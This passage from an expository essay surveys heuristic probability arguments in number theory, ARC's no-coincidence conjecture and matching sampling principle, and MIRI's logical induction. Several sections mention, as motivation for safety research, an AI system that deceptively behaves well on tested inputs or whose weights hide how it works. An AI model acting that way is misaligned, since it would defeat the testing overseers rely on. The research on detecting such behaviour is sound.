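| N/(ln N)², with the same density throughout | 5,239 |
| Independence, with the higher density of primes among smaller numbers | 6,247 |
| The previous estimate multiplied by 1.32 | 8,248 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

The corrected estimate is off by 79. If the pairs occurred at random, the count would typically vary by about the square root of 8,248, or 91, so this is a very good fit. For the uncorrected estimate of 6,247, the typical variation would be about 79, but that estimate is off by 1,922, and nothing in the calculation indicated an error that large.

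*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) separates two sources of doubt about a heuristic estimate. The calculation measures chance, but not the possibility that someone will notice a new connection. The expected number of twin primes grows without limit, so the heuristic gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1. The same reasoning gives a probability of 1 to the false claim that infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 are both prime. One number in each pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

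In a 1951 lecture, Kurt Gödel gave an example of a claim with an estimated probability close to 1 that very little could change. He considered the claim that for every n from 2 upwards, some digit between the nth and the n²th decimal place of π is not 0. Suppose someone has checked this up to n = 10. It would fail at n = 11 only if 109 digits in a row were 0, which has a chance of 1 in 10^109 if the digits behave like random ones. Larger values of n add almost nothing to the chance of failure. The claim is now known to be true, because in 1953 Kurt Mahler proved a limit on how closely fractions can approximate π. This limit rules out such runs of zeros for every n above 42, and the first 1,764 digits confirm the remaining cases.

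### Programs that weigh heuristic arguments

Number theorists use judgement to decide which connections matter, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether a program could do the same. Their heuristic estimator takes a formal statement and a set of formal arguments about it, and returns a probability that the statement is true. It can also estimate a number, such as a count of primes. Unlike a proof checker, which accepts only complete proofs, the estimator always gives an answer, even with no arguments, and revises it when it receives more. It does not search for arguments itself.

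One of their examples shows how the revisions work. Does a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ have a solution in positive whole numbers? If b is at most a, the sum lies between a⁴ and 2a⁴. That range contains a⁴ numbers, of which a have the form a⁴ + b⁴ and about 0.19a are fourth powers. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of matches is about 0.19/a². Adding this up over all a, with the small cases rounded properly, gives a 2.8% chance of a solution. New arguments then change the estimate:

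- For a = 6, the only candidate for c is 7, and 7⁴ − 6⁴ = 1,105 is not a fourth power. The estimate falls to 2.3%.
- Any solution whose numbers share a factor comes from a smaller solution, so it does not count as a separate chance. The estimate falls to 1.4%.
- Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range. The estimate rises to 1.7%.
- Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5. The estimate rises to 2.2%.

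Fermat proved that there is no solution, so the last two arguments moved the estimate in the wrong direction even though both were valid. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen even with an ideal estimator.

They want an estimator to have six properties. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates. Given a proof that a quantity cannot be negative, the estimate should not be negative either, whatever other arguments are added. Adding irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering arguments. If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product should be the product of their estimates.

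In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties. They did not prove that the properties are incompatible, but the properties conflicted in their best candidate, which tracks some correlations and sets the rest to zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and we have shown that the correlation is 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z. If we haven't worked out the correlation between X and Z, the candidate uses 0. It then estimates the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, although a square cannot be negative. Replacing negative estimates with 0 would be consistent with the proof that squares are nonnegative, but a simple version of this breaks the rule for sums. In this small case, guessing 0.81 for the missing correlation fixes the problem by giving an estimate of 0.42. They knew of no fast way to find a suitable guess for more complicated correlations.

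An estimator can also go wrong because of who chooses the arguments. Suppose a sum has 300 terms, of which 100 are 2 and 200 are −1, so the total is 0. Each argument reveals one term, and the estimator counts every hidden term as 0, the average. Two debaters take turns, one revealing only 2s to raise the estimate and the other revealing only −1s to lower it. After 100 turns each, the estimate is 100. Christiano and colleagues use a similar infinite sum to show that having two opposed debaters does not prevent cherry-picking. A reasoner would have to consider how each argument was selected, but their estimators don't have that information. They think the problem may be confined to badly behaved quantities.

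### Errors that an estimator could have predicted

The 2022 paper states that the estimates need not be calibrated. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to asking for calibration, proposing that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

One example is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120, where each argument gives the estimator one digit. With no arguments, each digit counts as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the digit for √102 is 4, which lowers it to 90 again. After all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, the true value. Before the estimator receives the first digit, its estimate of its next estimate should also be 90. If that were 90.5, its current estimate should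 already be 90.5. In symbols, G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′), where G is the estimator, Y the quantity, Π a set of arguments and Π′ a smaller set taken from it. Probability theory has the same rule for averages, called the law of iterated expectations.

A second condition is that the estimator's error should be uncorrelated with any estimate based on arguments it already has. Otherwise, adding some multiple of that estimate to the answer would improve it.

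An estimator could satisfy the first rule by detecting questions about its own later answers and repeating its current one. The researchers therefore tried a test that compares estimates with true values. Over a specified distribution of similar problems, the average error should be zero, and the errors should be uncorrelated with a given list of simpler estimates. For one natural family of problems, they proved that finding the best weighted sum of just two estimates is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem in NP. Approximate versions are feasible in some cases.

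The test also allows strange answers. The permanent of a 2 × 2 grid of numbers is the sum of its two diagonal products, so a grid of four 1s has permanent 2. Two heuristic estimates, one from the row totals and one from the column totals, both give exactly 2 for this grid. But the weighted sum that works best over random grids, whose entries are as often negative as positive, is two-thirds of the sum of the two estimates, which gives 2.67 for the grid of 1s. A combination of three such estimates even gives negative answers for some grids of positive numbers. Christiano and colleagues concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

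### Four failures and their causes

With no satisfactory program to do the weighing, confidence in heuristic reasoning has to come from its record, which includes some well-known failures.

The Mertens conjecture concerns a running total in which each whole number scores 0 if it is divisible by a square larger than 1. Otherwise it scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. In 1897, after checking up to 10,000, Franz Mertens conjectured that the total for the numbers up to x never reaches √x in size once x is above 1. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985 without finding a specific x. Mertens's mistake was to trust the checked cases. Treating the scores as independent coin flips gives the right answer about the conjecture, because a running total of flips, scored +1 or −1, would exceed √x in size infinitely often. But it greatly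 overestimates how often this happens. After x flips, the total is that large about a third of the time, whereas Greg Hurst later computed the actual totals up to 10^16 and found no counterexample.

A similar thing happened with π(x), the number of primes up to x. The function li(x) estimates π(x) by adding up the density 1/ln t for t up to x. At one million, li(x) is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. Computed values of li(x) are consistently too high, but in 1914 John Littlewood proved that the sign of π(x) − li(x) changes infinitely often. The first change probably comes near 1.4 × 10^316. li(x) is usually too high because it is closer to a count that also includes the squares of primes, each counted as one half. These squares account for about 84 of the excess of 130 at one million. Irregularities in the primes sometimes outweigh this bias, but they grow relative to it so slowly that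 no feasible table would show a sign change.

Harald Cramér's model treats each number n as prime with an independent chance of 1/ln n. For large x, it predicts about (ln x)² primes in a stretch of length (ln x)³ just above x. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that, however large x gets, some of these stretches have too many primes by a fixed percentage and others too few. The independence assumption fails because of divisibility by small primes, which also produced the factor of 1.32 for twin primes. Mathematicians had expected this effect to average out over stretches this long.

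The clearest example of a failed heuristic in the 2022 paper concerns sums of two cubes. The argument used above for fourth powers predicts about three solutions of a³ + b³ = c³ with numbers up to a million, and more beyond that, so it gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, but there is none. By the same estimate, the chance of finding none up to a million was about 5%, which hinted that something was wrong. The heuristic treated the possible solutions as independent, and Christiano and colleagues trace the error to a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

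The same heuristic predicts that a related equation, a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, very thinly spread. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that it has none, and Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

In the first two failures, people extrapolated from a range where the decisive effect was still too small to see. In the other two, the calculation treated events as independent when they had a shared cause. In all four, the evidence looked stronger than it was because nobody had allowed for the chance that the argument missed something. A forecaster can include that chance in the estimate. If a heuristic argument gives a claim a probability of 1, but one such argument in twenty misses something decisive, and the claim is then as likely to be false as true, the credence should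 be 97.5%.

The one-in-twenty figure has to come from a record of comparable arguments. It cannot be estimated from four famous failures, which people remember because they are unusual. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this estimate too seriously, because without a formal standard nobody can measure how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

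### Algorithms and strategies

Some claims about algorithms can be given a probability by treating the algorithm's behavior as random. SHA-256 is a widely used function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. If its outputs behave like random strings, each of the 2^256 possible 256-bit inputs has a 1 in 2^256 chance of producing all zeros, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), cites earlier heuristic work on randomly generated logic puzzles and on patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a simple computer simulation.

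The claim that no fast algorithm exists for some problem is different because it covers every possible program. If each of infinitely many programs had the same small, independent chance of solving the problem, one of them would almost certainly succeed, whatever the problem was. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with the standard axioms of mathematics. If each of the infinitely many possible proofs had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, the axioms would almost certainly be inconsistent. They think a good estimator would need an argument from the structure of the axioms to overturn this default estimate.

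For P versus NP, Gowers relies on a looser principle, that an apparent miracle in mathematics must have a reason. It would be a miracle if answers that are easy to check were always easy to find. Gowers also quotes an argument by Aaronson. Researchers have found fast algorithms for thousands of problems and proved that thousands of others are NP-complete, meaning that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. A single problem on both lists would prove that P equals NP, and no one has found one. The lists come very close for a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A fast algorithm can satisfy about 7/8 of the conditions in a puzzle, and Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-complete.

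Strategies in a debate are also hard to model. Suppose a dishonest debater has ten possible moves and the honest one has ten possible replies to each. If every reply has an independent one-in-two chance of working, the probability that every move has a working reply is 99%. If the chance is one in ten, the probability is 1.4%. The rules of the debate don't determine which chance to use. The replies also aren't independent. With a fast factoring method, all of Bob's replies in the debate about primes would succeed together, much as the solutions for cubes fail together.

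The credence that Bob cannot always win therefore depends on other evidence that factoring is hard. Many people have looked for a fast method and failed. But Gowers notes that the best known methods are already far faster than trying every factor, and that a quantum computer could factor quickly. Factoring is also unusual among problems thought to be hard because, whether or not a number has a factor below a given size, there is a proof that can be checked quickly. Graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure, is another NP problem that seems hard but does not appear to be NP-complete. In 2017 László Babai found an unexpectedly fast algorithm for it.

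## The no-coincidence conjecture: a claim on which a research programme partly rests

The heuristic estimator that Christiano, Neyman and Xu hoped for can only do well if a good argument exists for it to use. Gowers's principle that every apparent miracle in mathematics has a reason suggests that one usually does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit behind that work, wants to apply the principle to neural networks. A trained network predicts text far better than a random one, which would be a miracle if nothing in its internal structure explained it. ARC hopes to describe that structure in a formal language, which a computer could use even if no human could read it, and then to calculate how often the network would do something catastrophic.

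The belief that such descriptions exist is too vague to prove or refute, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) presents a formal conjecture in the same spirit, which ARC had formulated in 2023. An introduction to the paper's forum version describes belief in this conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing" for belief in ARC's overall agenda.

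### The statement

The conjecture is about reversible circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates that turns one string of bits into another. It is reversible if every gate is reversible, and different inputs then always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

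According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, that receives a circuit C and a string of advice and meets two conditions:

- For every C with property P, there is an advice string, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice string exists.

ARC's example of a random circuit has n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned wires and is a random choice from the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

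With n = 10, the strings have 30 bits, and 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all 30-bit strings, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The probability that none does is (1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576, or about 1 in 10^445. For general n, it is about e^(−2^n).

Some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and the advice could point this out. Circuits can also have the property by chance, and at n = 10 many should, because there are more than 10^4,600 circuits of ARC's kind. As n grows, the probability that a circuit has the property by chance falls much faster than the number of circuits rises. At n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, each with a chance of about 1 in 10^455,000,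 so any circuit that has the property ought to have a structural reason for it. Under the conjecture, that reason also always fits into a short piece of advice.

V is allowed to make some mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves the first ten of its 30 bits alone and scrambles the other 20. Only 1,024 settings of those 20 bits end in ten zeros, so the expected number of bad outputs is 1, and there is about a 37% chance of none. Some circuits of this type therefore have the property with no further explanation. V has to accept them on the basis that the first ten bits are untouched, so it will probably also accept many similar circuits that lack the property. The 99% condition allows this because such circuits are rare.

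### Why 99% is different from 100%

The class coNP consists of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" answer has a short, quickly checked proof, whereas NP requires such proofs for "yes" answers. "Does C have property P?" is in coNP because one input that violates the property proves that the answer is no.

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is also as hard as any question in coNP. Given a logic puzzle with n unknown bits, a programmer can build a reversible circuit that leaves its input unchanged if the first n bits solve the puzzle, and otherwise flips the last n bits. An input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros only if its first n bits solve the puzzle, so the circuit has property P exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

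A verifier that never accepted a circuit without the property would therefore give every unsolvable puzzle a short proof that it is unsolvable, which would make NP equal to coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, such a verifier exists, so changing 99% to 100% makes the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists and the ARC researchers think the two classes differ.

They still expect the 99% version to be true, because V then only has to detect that a circuit does not look random. Almost all long random strings of bits are close to half zeros. Similarly, almost all large random circuits have typical proportions of the different gates, so V could accept any circuit with unusual proportions without checking whether it has the property. The equivalence is therefore only weak evidence against the conjecture.

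If NP equals coNP, the no-coincidence conjecture is true, provided that fewer than 1% of random circuits have the property. A refutation would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ. A critic could not refute the conjecture by constructing a family of circuits and proving that they all have the property, because a verifier could accept that proof as advice. The critic would have to show indirectly that every verifier fails on some circuit.

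The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. ARC thinks that, if true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, since it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. In that case, a probability assigned to the conjecture may never be scored.

### Evidence on each side

The main argument in favour is the one from n = 20, that the property is far too unlikely to arise by chance. ARC has also proved a similar statement about networks of points. With three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair from different groups linked with probability 1/100, there should be about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand, so ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. For large networks, short advice can explain such an excess, and a verifier can check that advice in little more time than it takes to read the list of links. ARC found this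 result uninteresting because triangle counts allow too few kinds of structure, and moved on to circuits.

They also drew small circuits at random from those with property P and found that the reason each circuit had it was immediately obvious. This is weaker evidence than it seems. With n = 10, a circuit has the property if one of the last ten bits passes through all 100 layers, each gate preserves or flips it regardless of the other bits, and the number of flips is odd, so that a 0 always becomes a 1. A random gate preserves or flips a given bit in this way with probability 1/35, so roughly 1 circuit in 10^154 has the property for this reason. That is far more common than 1 in 10^445, so a random sample of circuits with the property will contain almost nothing but obvious cases, whereas the conjecture covers every case.

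It might be possible to prove the conjecture using compression. Suppose V accepts a circuit whenever the advice is a fast program that prints the circuit and is at least eight bits shorter than the circuit's own description. If all descriptions of a given length are equally likely, there are too few such programs to cover 1% of circuits. The conjecture would follow if every circuit with property P had such a program. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) points out that any strange property implies a shorter description of a circuit that has it, such as "the 5,000th circuit with property P". But finding that circuit could require testing exponentially many others, and whether a fast program always exists is still unsolved.

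One proponent of the conjecture said in the forum discussion that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. A critic there argued that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them, and that any formal language for reasons will miss some truths, as every formal system of proof does. The ARC researchers replied that they need reasons only for outrageous coincidences, and that V does not have to treat the advice as a proof. This answers the objection about proofs but doesn't show that one fixed verifier can recognise every kind of reason.

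The Hadamard conjecture is an awkward case for the informal principle. The conjecture is that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but a former ARC researcher reported that the group could not find a simple heuristic argument for it. The informal notes *refuting NCP* record another sceptic's failed attempts to find a counterexample to the principle.

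### Making the conjecture stronger

De Bona, in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), asked whether a verifier V that errs on up to 1% of circuits would lead to one that errs less often. An error is a circuit that V accepts although it lacks property P. Each error has a short proof: the advice that V accepted and one input showing that the circuit lacks P. Because these proofs exist, complexity theory gives a fast way to translate any circuit C into a second circuit that lacks P exactly when C is an error.

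A stricter verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and its translation. If C has the property, so does its translation, and the stricter verifier still accepts. If V accepted C in error, it may reject the translation. De Bona assumes that each round catches at least a fixed fraction of the remaining errors. If that fraction were 10%, 44 rounds would cut the error rate from 1% to below 0.01%. The running time can grow steeply with each round, so the argument does not reach zero errors, which would imply NP = coNP.

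De Bona thinks the result should lower confidence in the original conjecture, though by an unclear amount, and leans towards thinking the conjecture false. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that the stronger version also seemed plausible, so even a proof without the extra assumption would not reduce his credence much. Both responses are coherent because, given the assumption, a person's credence in the original conjecture cannot exceed their credence in the stronger one, and they can meet this constraint by lowering the first or raising the second.

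### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, tried to bring the claim closer to real AI systems. They first asked when a random network behaves like a random function, since otherwise a strange output might not be a coincidence. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they showed that outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the function each neuron applies to its total input is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but the common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, meets it only if one subtracts a constant from its output.

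Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the conjecture concerns a random tanh network with n inputs, each 1 or −1, and n outputs. The supposed coincidence is that no input makes every output negative. They are agnostic about whether this conjecture is true.

The printed statement is false if the outputs are nearly independent. Each of the 2^n inputs has a 1 in 2^n chance of making every output negative, so the expected number that do is 1. About 37% of random networks would then have no such input, and so would have the property. V would have to accept all of these while accepting at most 1% of random networks, which is impossible. One repair is to require only that no input makes the first half of the outputs all negative. With n = 20, the expected number of such inputs is 1,024, so having none would again be astonishing.

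This is a failure of faithfulness. A formal statement is faithful if it expresses the claim it was meant to formalise, and the printed conjecture can be false for reasons unrelated to whether networks have explanations. It can also be true for such reasons. Circuits made only of Toffoli gates, a standard reversible gate, always map a string of zeros to itself. None of them has property P, so for these circuits a verifier that rejects everything would make ARC's conjecture true. ARC thinks its statement is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for one. Credence in the formal statement may therefore be higher than credence in the idea behind it.

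### What anyone has said about the odds

As of December 2026, ARC's conjecture has no known proof or refutation, and no researcher appears to have published a numerical credence in it. The nearest figures are for the whole agenda. The former ARC researcher wrote in 2025 that colleagues usually gave the group's ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, and that their own estimate was about 0%. Someone who gives the plans a 15% chance and thinks they can succeed only if the conjecture is true must give the conjecture at least 15%, but could also give it 90%.

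### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since organised its work around a different claim, the matching sampling principle. *Competing with sampling* (2025) motivates the principle with an example. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 10^18, so a developer who ran the system on random inputs would need about 10^18 runs to see one. A developer who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

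The principle is that every network architecture has an estimator of the network's average output that can match sampling. Whatever the network's parameters are, some explanation of roughly the same length as the parameters lets the estimator be as accurate as averaging over 1/ε² random inputs, in about the same time, for any tolerance ε. If ε is 0.01, the comparison is with an average over 10,000 inputs. An explanation could simply contain the answer, so the estimator has to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

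The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning that it works from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs and a rough structural argument suggests an average output of 0. Someone then tests 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation gives 100/2^100, because it counts only the cases it has checked. This matters for safety because a deceptive system might behave well on the inputs that people test. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can yet score a credence in the principle.

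ARC has made progress on random networks, for which the estimator needs no explanation. By late 2025, it had an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, and a sketch of a proof. The algorithm tracks averages, variances and more complicated correlations from one layer to the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents work on this problem. Trained networks are harder. In the 2026 account of ARC's agenda, one member concedes that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial case in which an estimator has to use structure, and calls continued failure "a huge red flag".

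### How much now rests on the conjecture

The newer plan depends less on the exact conjecture. A refutation would not affect the algorithms for random networks. For trained networks, ARC intends to record structure as training creates it, instead of looking for it afterwards. One reason is that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no fast observer can tell which one the rewritten code came from. A network's finished weights, if disguised in this way, could hide how the network works. Observing the training might avoid this problem. ARC also accepts explanations that the estimator cannot verify, provided they come from a process that observed the training.

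A refutation might therefore involve only strange circuits that training would never produce. A proof would not be enough for the plan, because short explanations could exist that nobody can find in time. The informal principle would matter as much after either result, because the plan fails if trained networks do surprising things for reasons the method cannot capture.

The former ARC researcher's main objection concerns facts that a network learns from data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the model explains those events. But if an explanation may assume that pattern without accounting for it, it might also assume that the model behaves well in tests, and so could miss deception. ARC's answer in 2026 is to treat the data and the model differently. Developers may measure how often users ask for help with homework by sampling,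 because that figure has not been optimised to mislead anyone. They must explain mechanistically what the model does with each request. This distinction is much clearer, but ARC has spent very little time on the technical problems of applying it.

### Acting at 20%, 60% and 95%

Suppose a researcher can spend a year developing methods that work only if the conjecture is true. That year is worth 10 units if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false, while a year on unrelated safety methods is worth 5 either way. The researcher could also first run a test that reveals whether the conjecture is true, which would subtract 1.5 units from the value of whichever option they then choose. These invented values illustrate how the best choice depends on the researcher's credence in the conjecture.

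| Credence in the conjecture | Build on it now | Work on something else | Test it, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | **5** | 4.5 |
| 60% | 6 | 5 | **6.5** |
| 95% | **9.5** | 5 | 8.25 |

If a researcher gives the conjecture a 20% chance of being true, they should work on methods that do not need complete explanations, such as better monitoring of a system's behaviour. At 60%, the best use of their time is to look for circuits with property P that resist every known kind of explanation, or small trained networks whose behaviour no estimator can predict. At 95%, they should stop asking whether explanations exist and try to design a specific verifier, or a way to find explanations during training.

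No real test would settle the conjecture, so any real test is worth less than the table suggests. For example, a failed search for hard circuits might raise a researcher's credence from 60% to 65%, which would not change the decision to build. A test is useful only to the extent that some possible result would lead the researcher to work on something else.

The choice also depends on calibration. Suppose the researcher assigns 95% to many claims like this one, but only 60% of them are true. Building at once then yields 6 units on average instead of the expected 9.5, while testing first would have yielded 6.5. A researcher who assigned 20% to the same claims would work on something else and get 5, losing 1.5 units through underconfidence, compared with 0.5 through overconfidence.

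## Logical induction: an algorithm with proved calibration properties

Only a track record could show whether 95% credences based on heuristic arguments deserve trust, and nobody has a systematic one. In *Logical Induction*, five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, present an algorithm and prove that it is calibrated in the long run (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The algorithm gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities day after day. Its properties follow from a single requirement that no fast betting strategy can make unlimited money from the probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

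### A market in mathematical sentences

The algorithm acts as a bookmaker. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The sentence's probability is the price at which the algorithm will both buy and sell that share. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.3, anyone can buy or sell a share of the sentence φ for 30 cents on day n.

A theorem prover keeps adding to a public list of theorems. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The traders are programs. For day n, each has time polynomial in n to work out a rule that turns the prices so far, including that day's, into orders. A trader can profit without knowing whether a sentence is true. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 45 cents, a trader can buy the first, sell the second and keep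 5 cents whatever φ means.

Suppose the price of "the 10^50th decimal digit of π is a 7" is 30 cents. A trader who sells one share receives 30 cents and will owe $1 if the digit is a 7, so it either gains 30 cents or loses 70 cents. One such bet shows little about the price. But if the market charges 30 cents for every sentence of this kind, and a tenth of the digits are 7s, each sale earns 20 cents on average. A trader who sells 1,000 shares before anyone has computed the digits can expect to gain $200, but it could lose $700, because nobody has ruled out that all 1,000 digits are 7s. A more careful trader waits for each digit before selling the next share, so it never has more than one open bet. Its total may fall at first, but over time it grows without limit, by about $20 per hundred digits. At a price of 10 cents, neither buying nor selling would earn anything on average.

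The formal definition treats open bets with the same caution. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem on that day's list true. As in Hacking's account, a plausible world may contain contradictions nobody has found yet. Let V(n, W) be the value, in world W, of all the cash and shares a trader has built up by day n. The trader exploits the market if V(n, W), over all days n and all worlds W plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

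This definition also counts gains on shares that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, spending $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The prices of unprovable sentences must therefore be consistent with one another too.

### Why such prices exist

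Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute a logical inductor for any computable list of theorems. The main difficulty is that the orders depend on the prices, and the prices have to allow for the orders. For example, a trader might buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. This trader profits at any price, because the sentence is true whenever the trader buys and false whenever it sells. The definition therefore requires orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do nothing at some price in between.

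When there are many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The theorem states that every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point unmoved. Here each point of the cube is a list of prices, and the map raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. At an unmoved point, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain in any world. A program can try lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to such a point that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. These gains add up to at most $1 over all days.

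The algorithm merges all efficient traders into a single fund. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, which covers every efficient trader, and adds one trader to the fund each day. For the kth trader and each whole number b, the fund contains a copy limited to losing at most b dollars in any plausible world. Each copy's trades are then divided by 2^(k+b), so the whole fund can lose at most $2. If an efficient trader could exploit the market, so could its copy with a large enough budget. The fund could too, because its other members can lose at most $2 in total. But the algorithm sets prices at which the fund never gains more than $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

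A fund of two traders shows how this moves a price. For the sentences about π, the first trader orders 5 × (0.1 − p) shares at a price of p dollars, so it sells above 10 cents and buys below. The second orders 5 × (0.3 − p). The first trader's copies have a total weight of 1/2 and the second's have 1/4, so their orders cancel at 16.7 cents. If each digit is revealed before the next bet, the second trader loses 6.7 cents per share on average. Once it has lost a dollar, its copy with a one-dollar budget has nothing left to bet. The second trader's weight then falls to 1/8, and the price falls to 14 cents. After it loses another dollar, the price falls to 12.2 cents.

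### Patterns in the prices

The price of every sentence φ converges to a limit, P∞(φ). If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could gain at least 20 cents per swing forever by buying low and selling high, without ever holding more than one share. The limits also obey the axioms of probability, so the price of every theorem tends to $1. The prices therefore approach logical omniscience but don't have to satisfy it on any given day.

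A program could easily reach the truth eventually by giving every sentence a probability of 0 until its proof turns up, and 1 afterwards. Abram Demski published an algorithm in 2012 whose probabilities also have coherent limits. According to *Inductive Coherence* (2016), Demski's approach requires certainty at stage n only about theorems with proofs of length n or less. In 2014, Paul Christiano likewise relaxed the rule that P(A) ≤ P(B) when A implies B, so that it applies only after someone has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rule leaves open what the probabilities should be before a proof is found.

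Their own answer begins with a theorem called provability induction. If an efficient program can list the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth theorem on day n, approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Suppose that an explicit honest strategy for some debate wins on every input. The sentence "This strategy wins on input number n" is quick to write, but proving it by checking every line of play may take exponentially long. The price of the nth such sentence on day n still approaches $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

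Provability induction is weak on its own because, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out, a function that gives probability 1 to everything also has this property. A matching theorem rules out that function by showing that the prices of refutable sentences must tend to 0. Prices must also become consistent with logical relations between sentences. In a finite debate that always has a winner, exactly one side can force a win. For large n, the prices of "Alice can force a win on input n" and "Bob can force a win on input n" must therefore add up to nearly $1 by day n, even if nobody can tell which is true.

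Most interesting families of claims mix true and false ones in no obvious order. For these, the relevant theorem concerns pseudorandom sequences. It applies to decidable sentences, those that the axioms either prove or refute. Let Tᵢ be 1 if the axioms prove φᵢ and 0 if they refute it. A weighting gives each sentence a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total, and so selects an endless subset of the sentences, some of them perhaps only in part. An efficient program must be able to write down a continuous rule that gives each weight from the prices so far. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting, the weighted share of true sentences tends to p:

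Σ wᵢTᵢ / Σ wᵢ → p

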